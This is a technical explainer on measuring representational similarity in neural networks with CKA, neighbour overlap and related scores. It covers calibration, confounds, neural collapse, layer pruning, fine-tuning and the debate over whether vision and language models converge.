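The method takes little compute because shuffling the inputs only reorders the rows and columns of an existing similarity matrix. On a graphics card from 2017, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap. The thresholds settled after about 50 shuffles, but Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. They developed the method to re-examine the claim that vision and language models are converging.

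The guarantee on false alarms depends on exchangeability, which means that if the two models are unrelated, the real matching of inputs is statistically no different from a shuffled one. This fails if the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video or several photographs of one object. Frames from one video are similar to each other in almost any model, and an ordinary shuffle breaks up these groups in one matrix but not in the other. The shuffled scores are then too low, and unrelated models can look related. Shuffling in a way that preserves the groups, for example by exchanging whole videos, avoids this problem.

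A significant result also shows only that the two models have something in common. It doesn't show that either of them has learned anything.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks with random weights can have very similar matrices on photographs, because photographs with similar pixels produce similar activations in almost any network, especially in the early layers. Shuffling destroys all agreement, so this kind still appears genuine after calibration, and debiasing doesn't remove it either.

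Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found a higher CKA between two random networks than between two trained ones. They made the random networks by adding strong noise to the weights of a trained image classifier, and the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original classifier and a version trained further on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95.

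Cui's team treats the similarity of the raw inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate, and removes it by regression:

1. Compute the similarity matrix K⁰ of the inputs themselves, for example from the pixels.
2. Find the multiple of K⁰ that fits the layer's matrix K best. The factor is a = Σᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)².
3. Subtract it, which leaves K − aK⁰. Do the same for the other layer, with its own factor.
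4. The difference may have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix can have. Set these to zero and rescale the rest.
5. Compute CKA from the two corrected matrices.

For RSA, the method uses squared distances instead and skips step 4, since a rank correlation works with any matrix. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor still doesn't change the corrected scores.

In the example, the correction lowered the random networks' score to 0.43 and the trained networks' score to 0.72, which restores the expected order. However, the example used only 20 images and ordinary CKA, so part of the 0.99 may come from having too few inputs and not from the similarity of the pixels.

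In a larger test, Cui and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test images to compare one classifier trained on ImageNet with each of 50 trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks, which they created by either adding noise to the weights or shuffling them. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified 0% and 28% of the trained pairs, respectively, while the corrected version identified all of them in both cases. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. Cui and colleagues suspect that the deeper layers really differ, because the two image collections contain different classes.

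The correction also helped with models trained further on a new kind of data. One would expect such a model to change more when the new data are less like the old. For a language model and four languages, the rank correlation between the similarity of the data and the similarity of the models was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. For four kinds of images, the correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.90. But the correction hardly improved predictions of how similarly two networks perform on distorted images, where the correlation rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

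Gröger and colleagues gave the same random inputs to unrelated random networks and found that the calibrated CKA stayed at zero, which seems to conflict with the idea of inherited similarity. It probably stayed at zero because random vectors with many coordinates are all about equally dissimilar, so the networks had almost no pattern of similarities to inherit. Photographs vary much more in how similar they are to one another.

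The method assumes that the similarity of the inputs contributes a multiple of K⁰ to K. Adding squares and higher powers of K⁰ hardly improved the fit in early layers and helped slightly in deeper ones. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the similarity matrix of the previous layer instead of that of the inputs. This identified more trained networks in the deeper blocks, but it discards everything that the earlier layers have computed. The standard version can also remove too much. If the task requires two trained networks to preserve a distinction that is visible in the pixels, the correction subtracts their agreement on it.

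## What one network's matrices show

A single matrix shows which inputs a layer represents similarly, and comparing the matrices of successive layers shows where in the network these similarities change. However, some patterns in the matrices come from the method or from a few unusual inputs.

### Reading a sorted matrix

Researchers usually draw S as a heatmap, with brighter colours for higher cosines, and place inputs of the same class next to each other. Suppose a network is given photographs of cats, dogs and trucks, plus a blank image. For a cat photograph, 30% of the squared length of one layer's activation vector comes from a neuron that every input activates, 30% from an animal neuron, 30% from a cat neuron and 10% from a neuron that only this photograph activates. Dog photographs follow the same pattern, with a dog neuron in place of the cat neuron. For a truck photograph, 30% comes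 from the shared neuron, 60% from a truck neuron and 10% from the photograph's own neuron. The blank image activates only the shared neuron.

| S | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Cat 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Dog 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Dog 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
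| Truck 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Truck 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Blank | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |

Each of the three bright 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal corresponds to one class. The cat and dog blocks lie inside a larger, dimmer block with cosines of 0.6, so the layer also groups animals together. A hierarchy of classes produces nested blocks like these. The cosine of 0.3 between animals and trucks is the layer's baseline similarity, which appears as a uniform background across the heatmap.

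The blank image produces a stripe, meaning a row and column of nearly constant brightness. Its cosine with a truck is 0.55, higher than a dog's cosine with the truck. The blank image's activation vector consists entirely of what the photographs' vectors have in common. An input that activates only one neuron, which no other input activates, would produce a dark stripe of zeros. In the raw Gram matrix K, an input with a very long activation vector also produces a stripe, because its length multiplies every entry in its row.

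In a layer with a baseline of 0.95, all of these patterns lie between 0.95 and 1, so a colour scale from 0 to 1 makes the whole heatmap look equally bright. Centring the activations or narrowing the colour scale makes the blocks visible again. But a narrow scale can also make differences of 0.001 look large, so interpreting the heatmap requires checking the range on the colour bar.

### Patterns that the method creates

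If the class labels come from outside the network, a bright block is evidence that the layer groups the class together. One can check this by subtracting the average cosine similarity between classes from the average within classes, then repeating the calculation with shuffled labels.

Sorting by the cosines themselves is riskier because it can create a pattern in data that contain no groups. Suppose 1,000 inputs have activation vectors in random directions in a layer of 96 neurons. The cosines scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, but each input's closest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.3 because it is the highest of 999 values. An algorithm that places similar inputs side by side will therefore draw a bright band along the diagonal.

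Clustering has the same problem. The popular method k-means divides the inputs into a chosen number of groups so that each input is close to the centre of its group, and it always returns that number of groups. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, applied it to the average activations of vocabulary tokens in language models. By one measure, the clusters were hundreds of times better separated than random groups of the same tokens. He then generated points with no real groups, drawn from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations. The token clusters were only 1.1 to 1.75 times better separated than the clusters k-means found in these artificial points. Abrahao calls this factor a lower bound, since real groups contribute to the variances that the artificial points copy.

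Multidimensional scaling turns the matrix into a map by placing the inputs in a plane so that the distances between them match the distances between their activation vectors as closely as possible. The classical version takes its coordinates from the two eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix with the largest eigenvalues, so the map is accurate if those two eigenvalues make up most of the total. Three class means always fit in a plane exactly, so a map of the average cat, dog and truck would correctly show the cat closest to the dog.

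A two-dimensional map cannot accurately show ten classes that are all equally far from one another. Their centred Gram matrix has nine equal nonzero eigenvalues, so two coordinates capture only 2/9, or 22%, of the variance. Some classes therefore appear closer together than others on the map, and tiny fluctuations determine which ones. This matters in practice because fully trained classifiers place classes at nearly equal distances.

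### The end of classifier training

A classifier often stops making mistakes on its training images long before training ends. The loss, which also penalises correct answers given with low confidence, continues to fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied the last layer before the output during this phase and described a pattern they call neural collapse:

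- The activation vectors of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- After subtraction of the global mean, the class means converge to equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of the C classes. This arrangement is known as a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- The output weights for each class line up with its centred mean.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is closest.

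In a similarity matrix, the cosines within a class approach 1. After centring, the cosines between classes all approach the same negative value, which is −0.5 for three classes, −0.11 for ten and −0.001 for 1,000. The heatmap then shows equally bright squares along the diagonal on a uniform background. Nested blocks disappear because, in a fully collapsed layer, the activations for cat images are no more similar to those for dogs than to those for trucks.

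Part of this pattern is automatic, because C centred vectors of equal length always have an average cosine of −1/(C − 1). Abrahao therefore rejects averages near this value as evidence of collapse, including some he reported in an earlier version of his paper. The informative measurement is the spread of the individual cosines. Papyan and colleagues measured this and found that the angles became more equal during training, so the objection does not undermine their result.

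### Why nonnegative activations give zeros

Many image classifiers apply a ReLU just before this last layer, so the lowest possible cosine between two class means is 0. This value and −1/(C − 1) describe the same arrangement. Suppose the C class means have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal, and let μ be their average.

1. The dot product of any class mean with μ is 1/C, and the dot product of μ with itself is also 1/C.
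2. For two different classes, the dot product after subtracting μ from both means is 0 − 1/C − 1/C + 1/C = −1/C.
3. The squared length of each centred mean is 1 − 2/C + 1/C = (C − 1)/C.
4. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives −1/(C − 1).

With three classes, the means (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Any two of them are 90 degrees apart when measured from the origin. Centring moves the origin to the centre of the triangle, so they become 120 degrees apart, but the distances between them stay the same.

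Only the uncentred matrix can show whether the class means are orthogonal. If all C class means have the same length and the same cosine ρ with one another, centring changes the cosine between each pair to −1/(C − 1) for any ρ below 1. Collapsed classes whose means have a cosine of 0.3 therefore look identical after centring to collapsed classes whose means have a cosine of 0.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) derives the orthogonal arrangement for two-layer ReLU networks trained on a certain type of well-separated data. Activation vectors in the same class converge in direction but can keep different lengths. Dividing each vector by its length makes the collapse exact, so the cosines within a class reach 1. The centred class means form an exact simplex only if the uncentred means have equal lengths.

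According to *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), the output layer's biases cancel the contribution of the global mean. This has the same effect as centring the activations, so they do not need to be centred beforehand.

### How general neural collapse is

The original evidence came from seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and three types of convolutional network. For each of the 21 combinations, Papyan and colleagues trained 10 or 25 networks (480 in total) to choose the learning rate, and analysed only the one with the lowest test error. Every class had the same number of images, and training ran for 300 or 350 passes through the data, without the usual random crops and flips. The pattern appeared across these combinations, and the networks became more accurate and more robust as it developed.

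All the matrices in these experiments would come from training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also examined test images and found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on them. In several settings, networks with stronger collapse on the training images did worse on test images or when reused for another task. A matrix of training images can therefore show nearly perfect blocks while the same layer still mixes up the classes of new images, so computing a matrix for test images too is worthwhile.

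Language models violate the usual conditions for collapse. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) lists two of these conditions, which are that every class has the same number of examples and that there are more neurons than classes. When a model predicts the next token, each token in the vocabulary is a class. The vocabulary usually has far more tokens than a layer has neurons, and some tokens are thousands of times more frequent than others. Most texts also have several plausible continuations.

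*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports that models trained on next-token prediction with balanced classes tend towards collapse. Variation within classes decreased during training, and the class means moved towards the simplex arrangement, especially in larger models.

Pretrained language models do not behave like this. Abrahao analysed 14 of them, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by recording their activations on Wikipedia text in the second-to-last layer. He grouped the activations by the token that came next, sorted the tokens into ten broader categories with k-means, and divided the total variance into three parts:

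| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

Full collapse would reduce the first share to 0. If the centred activation vectors have similar lengths, a share of 79–91% means that two contexts followed by the same token have an average centred cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.2. A heatmap sorted by next token would then show faint blocks at best. The shares hardly changed with model size, so larger models of this kind are unlikely to collapse.

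The categories were clearest early in training. In the Pythia models, their share of the variance peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes.

Abrahao argues that a language model's activations cannot collapse if the choice between tokens in a category depends on the context, because they must vary enough to carry that information. He proves this for a simple binary case. The measurements only partly support the explanation. Categories whose tokens depended more on context had larger differences between the tokens' average activations, but not a larger total variance. The explanation is therefore weakest for the largest share of the variance, which is the variation between contexts before the same token.

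### Maps of a network's layers

Comparing every pair of layers in a network gives a table with one row and one column per layer instead of per input. If Kₐ is the Gram matrix of layer a, the entry for layers a and b is CKA(Kₐ, K_b). The diagonal is 1 because each entry there compares a layer with itself. A block of high values means that several successive layers arrange the inputs in nearly the same way.

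Kornblith and colleagues used similarity matrices to study what happens when a network is too deep. They started with a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but increasing it further reduced accuracy. In the network eight times as deep, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one.

They checked this by training a linear classifier on each layer's activations. In the shallower networks, these classifiers became more accurate from layer to layer. In the deepest network, the accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through, so the remaining layers added nothing that a linear classifier could use.

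The maps can also reflect the architecture. In a ResNet, residual connections add the input of each block of layers to its output. The map of a 62-layer ResNet had a grid pattern because the activations just after these additions were similar to one another, while those inside the blocks were not. Mapping the two kinds of layer separately removes the grid.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, computed similarity matrices for ResNets of different depths and widths. In the matrices of large networks they found a big bright square, mostly in the later layers, which they called the block structure. Whether the square appeared depended on the network's size relative to its training set. Narrow networks that lacked the square when trained on all the images developed one when trained on only a fraction of them.

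In each layer of the square, most of the variance in the activations lay along one direction, and this direction ordered the images the same way from layer to layer. CKA weights each direction by its variance, so agreement on the dominant direction is enough for a score near 1. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this direction from the activations, the square almost disappeared.

Other tests suggested that the layers in the square did little. Linear classifiers trained on their activations hardly improved from one layer to the next, and deleting blocks of layers from the middle part of the network barely changed its accuracy. In networks without the square, similar deletions reduced accuracy substantially. However, the ReLUs inside the square switched on and off about as much as those elsewhere, so these layers were not simply passing on their input.

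### Blocks caused by a few images

Two years later, the same team traced the square to a small number of images. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) projected the activations of every test image onto the dominant direction. A few images had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images shared a blue background in one ResNet-164 and a white background in another that differed only in its starting weights.

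Removing the 10% of images with the largest values eliminated the square in all three training runs of this network. In one of them, removing 1% was enough.

A calculation shows how so few images can have such a large effect. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 images have activation vectors that point in the same direction and are 30 times as long as the others, and the remaining cosines have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The ten images fill 100 of K's million cells with values of 900, and these 100 cells make up more than 99% of the sum of squares. If two layers share these ten images, their CKA is close to 1 however they represent the other 990.

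Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the background colour itself caused the long activation vectors. They filled a whole picture with the colour of a dominant image's top left pixel. These plain pictures produced even longer vectors than the originals. The network with the blue images responded strongly to plain blue but not to plain white, and the other network did the reverse. Randomly changing the colours of the training images weakened the square.

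Using cosines instead of raw dot products removes differences in vector length, which makes the squares in the maps fainter but doesn't eliminate them. A simple precaution is to recompute a map without the inputs that have the longest activation vectors. If a square disappears, its layers represent those inputs similarly but may not represent the rest similarly.

### Which layers can be removed

If two successive layers represent the inputs almost identically, the model might work without one of them. Removing layers would make language models cheaper to run, so many researchers have looked for a similarity score that identifies dispensable ones.

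The most common score is the cosine between a token's activation vectors before and after a layer, so it doesn't use a matrix between inputs. A cosine near 1 means that the layer barely changes the vector, which supposedly makes the layer unimportant. Unlike CKA, this score is sensitive to rotations, so a layer that rotated all its inputs in the same way could have a low cosine but a CKA of 1.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy three language models lost on ten datasets when individual layers were removed. Removing layers that changed their input more tended to reduce accuracy more, but the absolute correlation was moderate in Pythia (0.46), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15). Layer 16 of OLMo changed its input very little, yet removing it reduced accuracy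 by 66% on average.

They also prove that for any dataset, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy in which removing the layer that changes its input the least, as measured by this score, makes every answer wrong. Removing a layer can do this if later layers amplify its small change. For example, the vectors (100, 0.1) and (100, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.999998, but a later layer that uses only the sign of the second number treats them as opposites. The other layers can meanwhile make large changes that don't affect the answer. The dominant neurons in many language models make this error more likely, because they keep the cosine high however much the other neurons change.

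CKA identifies dispensable layers better in some models than in others. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, removed two to four consecutive layers from seven language models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. The table gives the results for pairs of layers in four of the models. The last column is the rank correlation, over all pairs, between CKA and the perplexity after removal. It should be close to −1 if high CKA identifies dispensable layers.

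| Model | Perplexity of the full model | After removing a high-CKA pair | After removing a low-CKA pair | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 30.4 | 76.3 | 233.1 | −0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 32.4 | 178.5 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 88.9 | 901.9 | −0.69 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 | +0.18 |

In the Pythia and OLMo models, the correlations for blocks of two to four layers ranged from −0.44 to −0.81. In Amber-7B they were close to zero, and removing the pair with the high CKA raised perplexity more. Removing even the better choices in the table raised perplexity by at least two thirds, so no pair was redundant.

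Some of CKA's success may come from the first few layers. In the Pythia models, the blocks with the lowest CKA were nearly always among the early layers, where removal hurts performance most, so simply keeping the first layers might have worked almost as well as using CKA. Hinostroza's team left out the first and last two layers for this reason, and that choice could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

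Kim and Lim propose to measure how much two layers depend on each other instead. If g(h) is what the later layer adds to its input h, and f(h) is what the earlier layer adds, the dependence is

g(h + f(h)) − g(h),

the change in the later layer's contribution when the earlier layer is present. Pairs with a high CKA tended to depend less on each other in all seven models. In Amber-7B, this measure predicted the damage from removal better than CKA, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.57. But for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, its correlations were only 0.05 and 0.11, far weaker than CKA's. So neither score can replace the direct test of removing the layers and measuring the result.

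### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower task. The model keeps its architecture, so each layer can be compared with itself before and after fine-tuning. CKA between the two versions shows how much fine-tuning has changed the similarities between inputs at that layer.

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct separately for translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, in both directions. Each version trained on between 5 and 10 million sentence pairs. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each translated sentence and compared every layer with the original model. For translations out of English, the CKA was

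- 0.985 on average in layers 0 to 11
- 0.921 in layers 12 to 27
- 0.64 in layers 28 to 36

At layer 36, the last one, the CKA score was only 0.27 for translations into Hindi, 0.29 for Bengali, and 0.15 for Tamil and Telugu, but still 0.69 to 0.82 for translations into English. A likely reason is that the last layer prepares the choice of the next token. The original model already wrote good English but translated poorly into the four Indian languages, so more had to change for them. Gain and colleagues used ordinary CKA, which gives scores that are too high when there are too few inputs, so that error can't explain the low ones.

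They conclude that the change is concentrated in the last layer, but their averages make this doubtful. For translations out of English, the CKA was about 0.91 at layer 34 and 0.86 at layer 35. The average for layers 28 to 36 was 0.64, so layers 28 to 33 would have to average about 0.63. Unless the averages were calculated differently, fine-tuning also changed those layers considerably.

An experiment with merged models supports the broader conclusion that the late layers matter. Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one. On translations out of English, the best merged model averaged 23.7 on chrF, a measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, compared with 51.6 for the separate models. Replacing its last five layers with those of the model for the target language raised the score to 36.4. Replacing five randomly chosen earlier layers raised it only to 25.0.

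A large change in a layer doesn't imply that the new task relies mainly on that layer. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To find the parts that each task relied on, they estimated how much the output would change if a part received its signal from a corrupted input, such as a review with the emotional words masked. They confirmed the estimates by actually replacing the signals of the important parts, which harmed performance far more than replacing the same number of random ones. The important parts were concentrated in a few layers, mostly not the ones that fine-tuning had changed the most.

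## What comparisons between networks show

A model and its fine-tuned version share a starting point, so their similarity matrices should agree to some extent. If the matrices of networks that start from different random weights also agree, then the data, the task or the architecture must have led the networks to arrange the inputs in similar ways.

### Matching layers between networks

Kornblith and colleagues used a problem with a known answer to test which scores can detect such agreement. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should resemble the corresponding layer of the other more than any other layer. They trained ten such convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each score picked the right layer, excluding the output layer.

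| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA without the weakest directions (SVCCA) | 9.9% or 15.1% |
| CCA weighted by importance (PWCCA) | 11.1% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Most versions of CCA did about as well as chance, which is 11% with nine layers to choose from. The mean correlation did much worse, which suggests a systematic bias towards certain layers, probably those with many neurons, because they offer more combinations to correlate with. HSIC doesn't divide by the norms of the two matrices as CKA does, so layers with large activations can score highest whether or not they correspond. CKA with an RBF kernel did as well as linear CKA unless the bandwidth was very small.

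The contrast was much weaker in transformers. Kornblith's team trained ten translation models and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders on 75,804 tokens. They recorded the activations at four points in each sublayer:

| Score | After normalisation | After scaling | After the attention or feed-forward step | After adding the result to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
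| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, medium bandwidth | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

Linear CKA beat CCA at only one of the four points. All layers in these models have the same width, so wider layers can't bias CCA's results, and there are far more tokens than neurons. Part of CKA's large lead in the first test therefore probably came from the unequal layer widths of the convolutional networks.

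Linear CKA beat CCA only after the scaling step, which multiplies each neuron by a learned constant. CCA ignores such changes, so its result stayed at 87.8%, while linear CKA rose from 78.6% to 95.6%. The learned constants must therefore be similar enough between networks to help identify a layer.

The test only checks whether the corresponding layer gets the highest score. A score of 0.5 for that layer and 0.4 for all others would pass, so passing doesn't mean corresponding layers are nearly identical.

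### Width, depth and training data

Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between convolutional networks of the same width rose towards 1 as the layers became wider, and that early layers approached 1 sooner than later ones. Most networks were more similar to others of their own width than to the widest ones.

Ordinary CKA's score for unrelated representations can also rise with width, but this error is probably small with 10,000 test images. Wide networks may also need less superposition, the storage of several features in overlapping directions.

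When Kornblith's team compared shallow and deep networks, the extra layers of the deep networks seemed to fit between the layers of the shallow ones, as if the deep networks transformed their input in the same way but in smaller steps.

One experiment tested the effect of the training data by comparing networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs in 100 classes. The early layers were similar and the later ones were not. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so the similarity between the early layers did not come only from the input images.

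Any two good classifiers place images of the same class together, which alone could produce a high CKA. To check for this, Kornblith and colleagues also computed CKA separately within each CIFAR-10 class and averaged the results. The values were similar to those for all images together, so two dog images with similar activations in one network also tended to have similar activations in another.

### The argument for convergence

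All of these networks worked on images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT, proposes more broadly that capable models are converging on one representation, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. It argues that images and texts both reflect the same world, so models that represent either one well should end up with the same statistical model of that world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

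Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards convergence. The more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which should stop large models from using their extra capacity to develop needlessly different ones.

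They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either.
2. A contrastive model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In the ideal case, the dot product of two activation vectors equals log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. This logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. If two events occur together twice as often as chance predicts, it is log 2 ≈ 0.69.
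3. These probabilities belong to the events, so they are the same for pictures and captions.
4. The Gram matrices of an ideal image model and an ideal text model therefore differ only by a constant added to every entry.

Centring removes this constant, so the two models would have a CKA of exactly 1. If the argument is right, they should therefore agree on all distances, not just on which inputs are close together.

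Real captions don't meet the first condition. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two types of data share limits how similar the models can become. They also don't expect the hypothesis to hold for specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein structures.

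### The evidence from images and text

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. They grouped the models by how well they performed on other visual tasks. The best models formed a tight cluster, while the weak ones differed from the best and from each other.

The comparison between images and text used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision model received the picture and the language model received the caption, so both similarity matrices had one row per pair. The score was the overlap between each pair's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. Longer and more detailed captions also increased the overlap.

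The two models with the highest overlap, 0.16, agreed on an average of only 1.6 of 10 neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance for 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. Language models that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Larger models tend to improve on both agreement and test scores, so this doesn't show that agreement helps.

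*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among models that predict how a visual scene will change, with limits that depend on the architecture. For several pairs of good models, a simple map from one model's activations to the other's preserved the ability to plan.

### What remains after calibration

Larger language models have more layers and wider ones, and both raise some similarity scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between images and text with calibrated scores, which subtract what shuffled pairs would produce. They used 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia and 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model. For each combination, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers and calibrated that maximum.

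The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability, measured by their rank in predicting text:

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 combinations) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

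Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on the same neighbourhoods but not the same global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis because Aristotle wrote about the relations between things.

A correlation of 0.45 is weak evidence of a trend because the 204 combinations involve only 12 language models. With 12 independent points, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in seven. The value also depends on the choice of vision models. The RV coefficient, which is the same as linear CKA for centred activations, fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on the 48 combinations with DINOv2.

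The result for debiased CKA is harder to explain. Debiasing already corrects for width, so the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 presumably comes from correcting for the search over layers. But that search has only a tiny effect for independent Gaussian layers, so it may not explain the whole drop.

Global agreement remained after calibration, with both CKA and neighbour overlap significantly above chance for all 204 combinations. However, most of the evidence that global agreement grows as language models improve disappeared.

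Gröger and colleagues say that their Aristotelian hypothesis "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on every input's neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not vice versa. The original evidence, neighbour overlap, survived the calibration. But the mathematical argument predicts matching Gram matrices, and the reanalysis found little sign that models are moving towards them. "Refines" is therefore a fair description of what happened to the evidence, but it understates the damage to the claim of a single shared representation.

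They also report that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. Their evidence is that RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1 showed no agreement beyond chance for most combinations, but this test could hardly have detected agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* gives the average cosine between an input and its nearest neighbour in the same 1,024 pairs as 0.80 for DINOv2 and 0.50 for the language model OpenLLaMA. For vectors of length one, a bandwidth of 0.1 turns these cosines into RBF similarities of about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻²². Both matrices are therefore almost exactly the identity matrix, which leaves only the diagonal to compare.

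### Neighbours in a larger collection

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, which may not be very close. If the collection contains only one other picture of a car, that picture can be the nearest neighbour in both models simply because there is no better candidate. With more pictures, the vision model might choose a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues, who give this example in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested the idea by searching for neighbours in much larger collections:

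| Collection | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million web pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. The overlap between two models of the same type, such as two vision models, stayed stable as the collection grew, so more specific neighbours do not make every pair of models diverge. The overlap between images and text also stayed stable when k grew with the collection so that it always covered the closest 1%.

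The trend with language ability was much weaker in a collection of a million pairs, and even in the original setup it levelled off for recent language models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. On their reading, the local agreement that survived Gröger's calibration and the global agreement whose trend vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap. The large collections support this reading, since the shared neighbourhoods count as local only in a small sample.

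### Which inputs are related and how far apart they are

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), Junwon You and colleagues object to the reanalysis for another reason. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so Gröger's comparison changed two things at once. Either could explain the lack of a trend in CKA.

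To separate them, the paper adds a global score that ignores distances. The score is the share of links that two minimum spanning trees have in common. On the same 1,024 pairs and 204 combinations of models, it also rose with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are related at both the local and global scales, and that the local interpretation is too narrow.

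The objection is sound, but spanning trees mostly reflect close neighbours, as explained earlier. A correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap is therefore not surprising, and it is little evidence of how the larger groups are arranged. The paper acknowledges that individual links need not be long. Counting only the links between separate groups would be a more convincing test.

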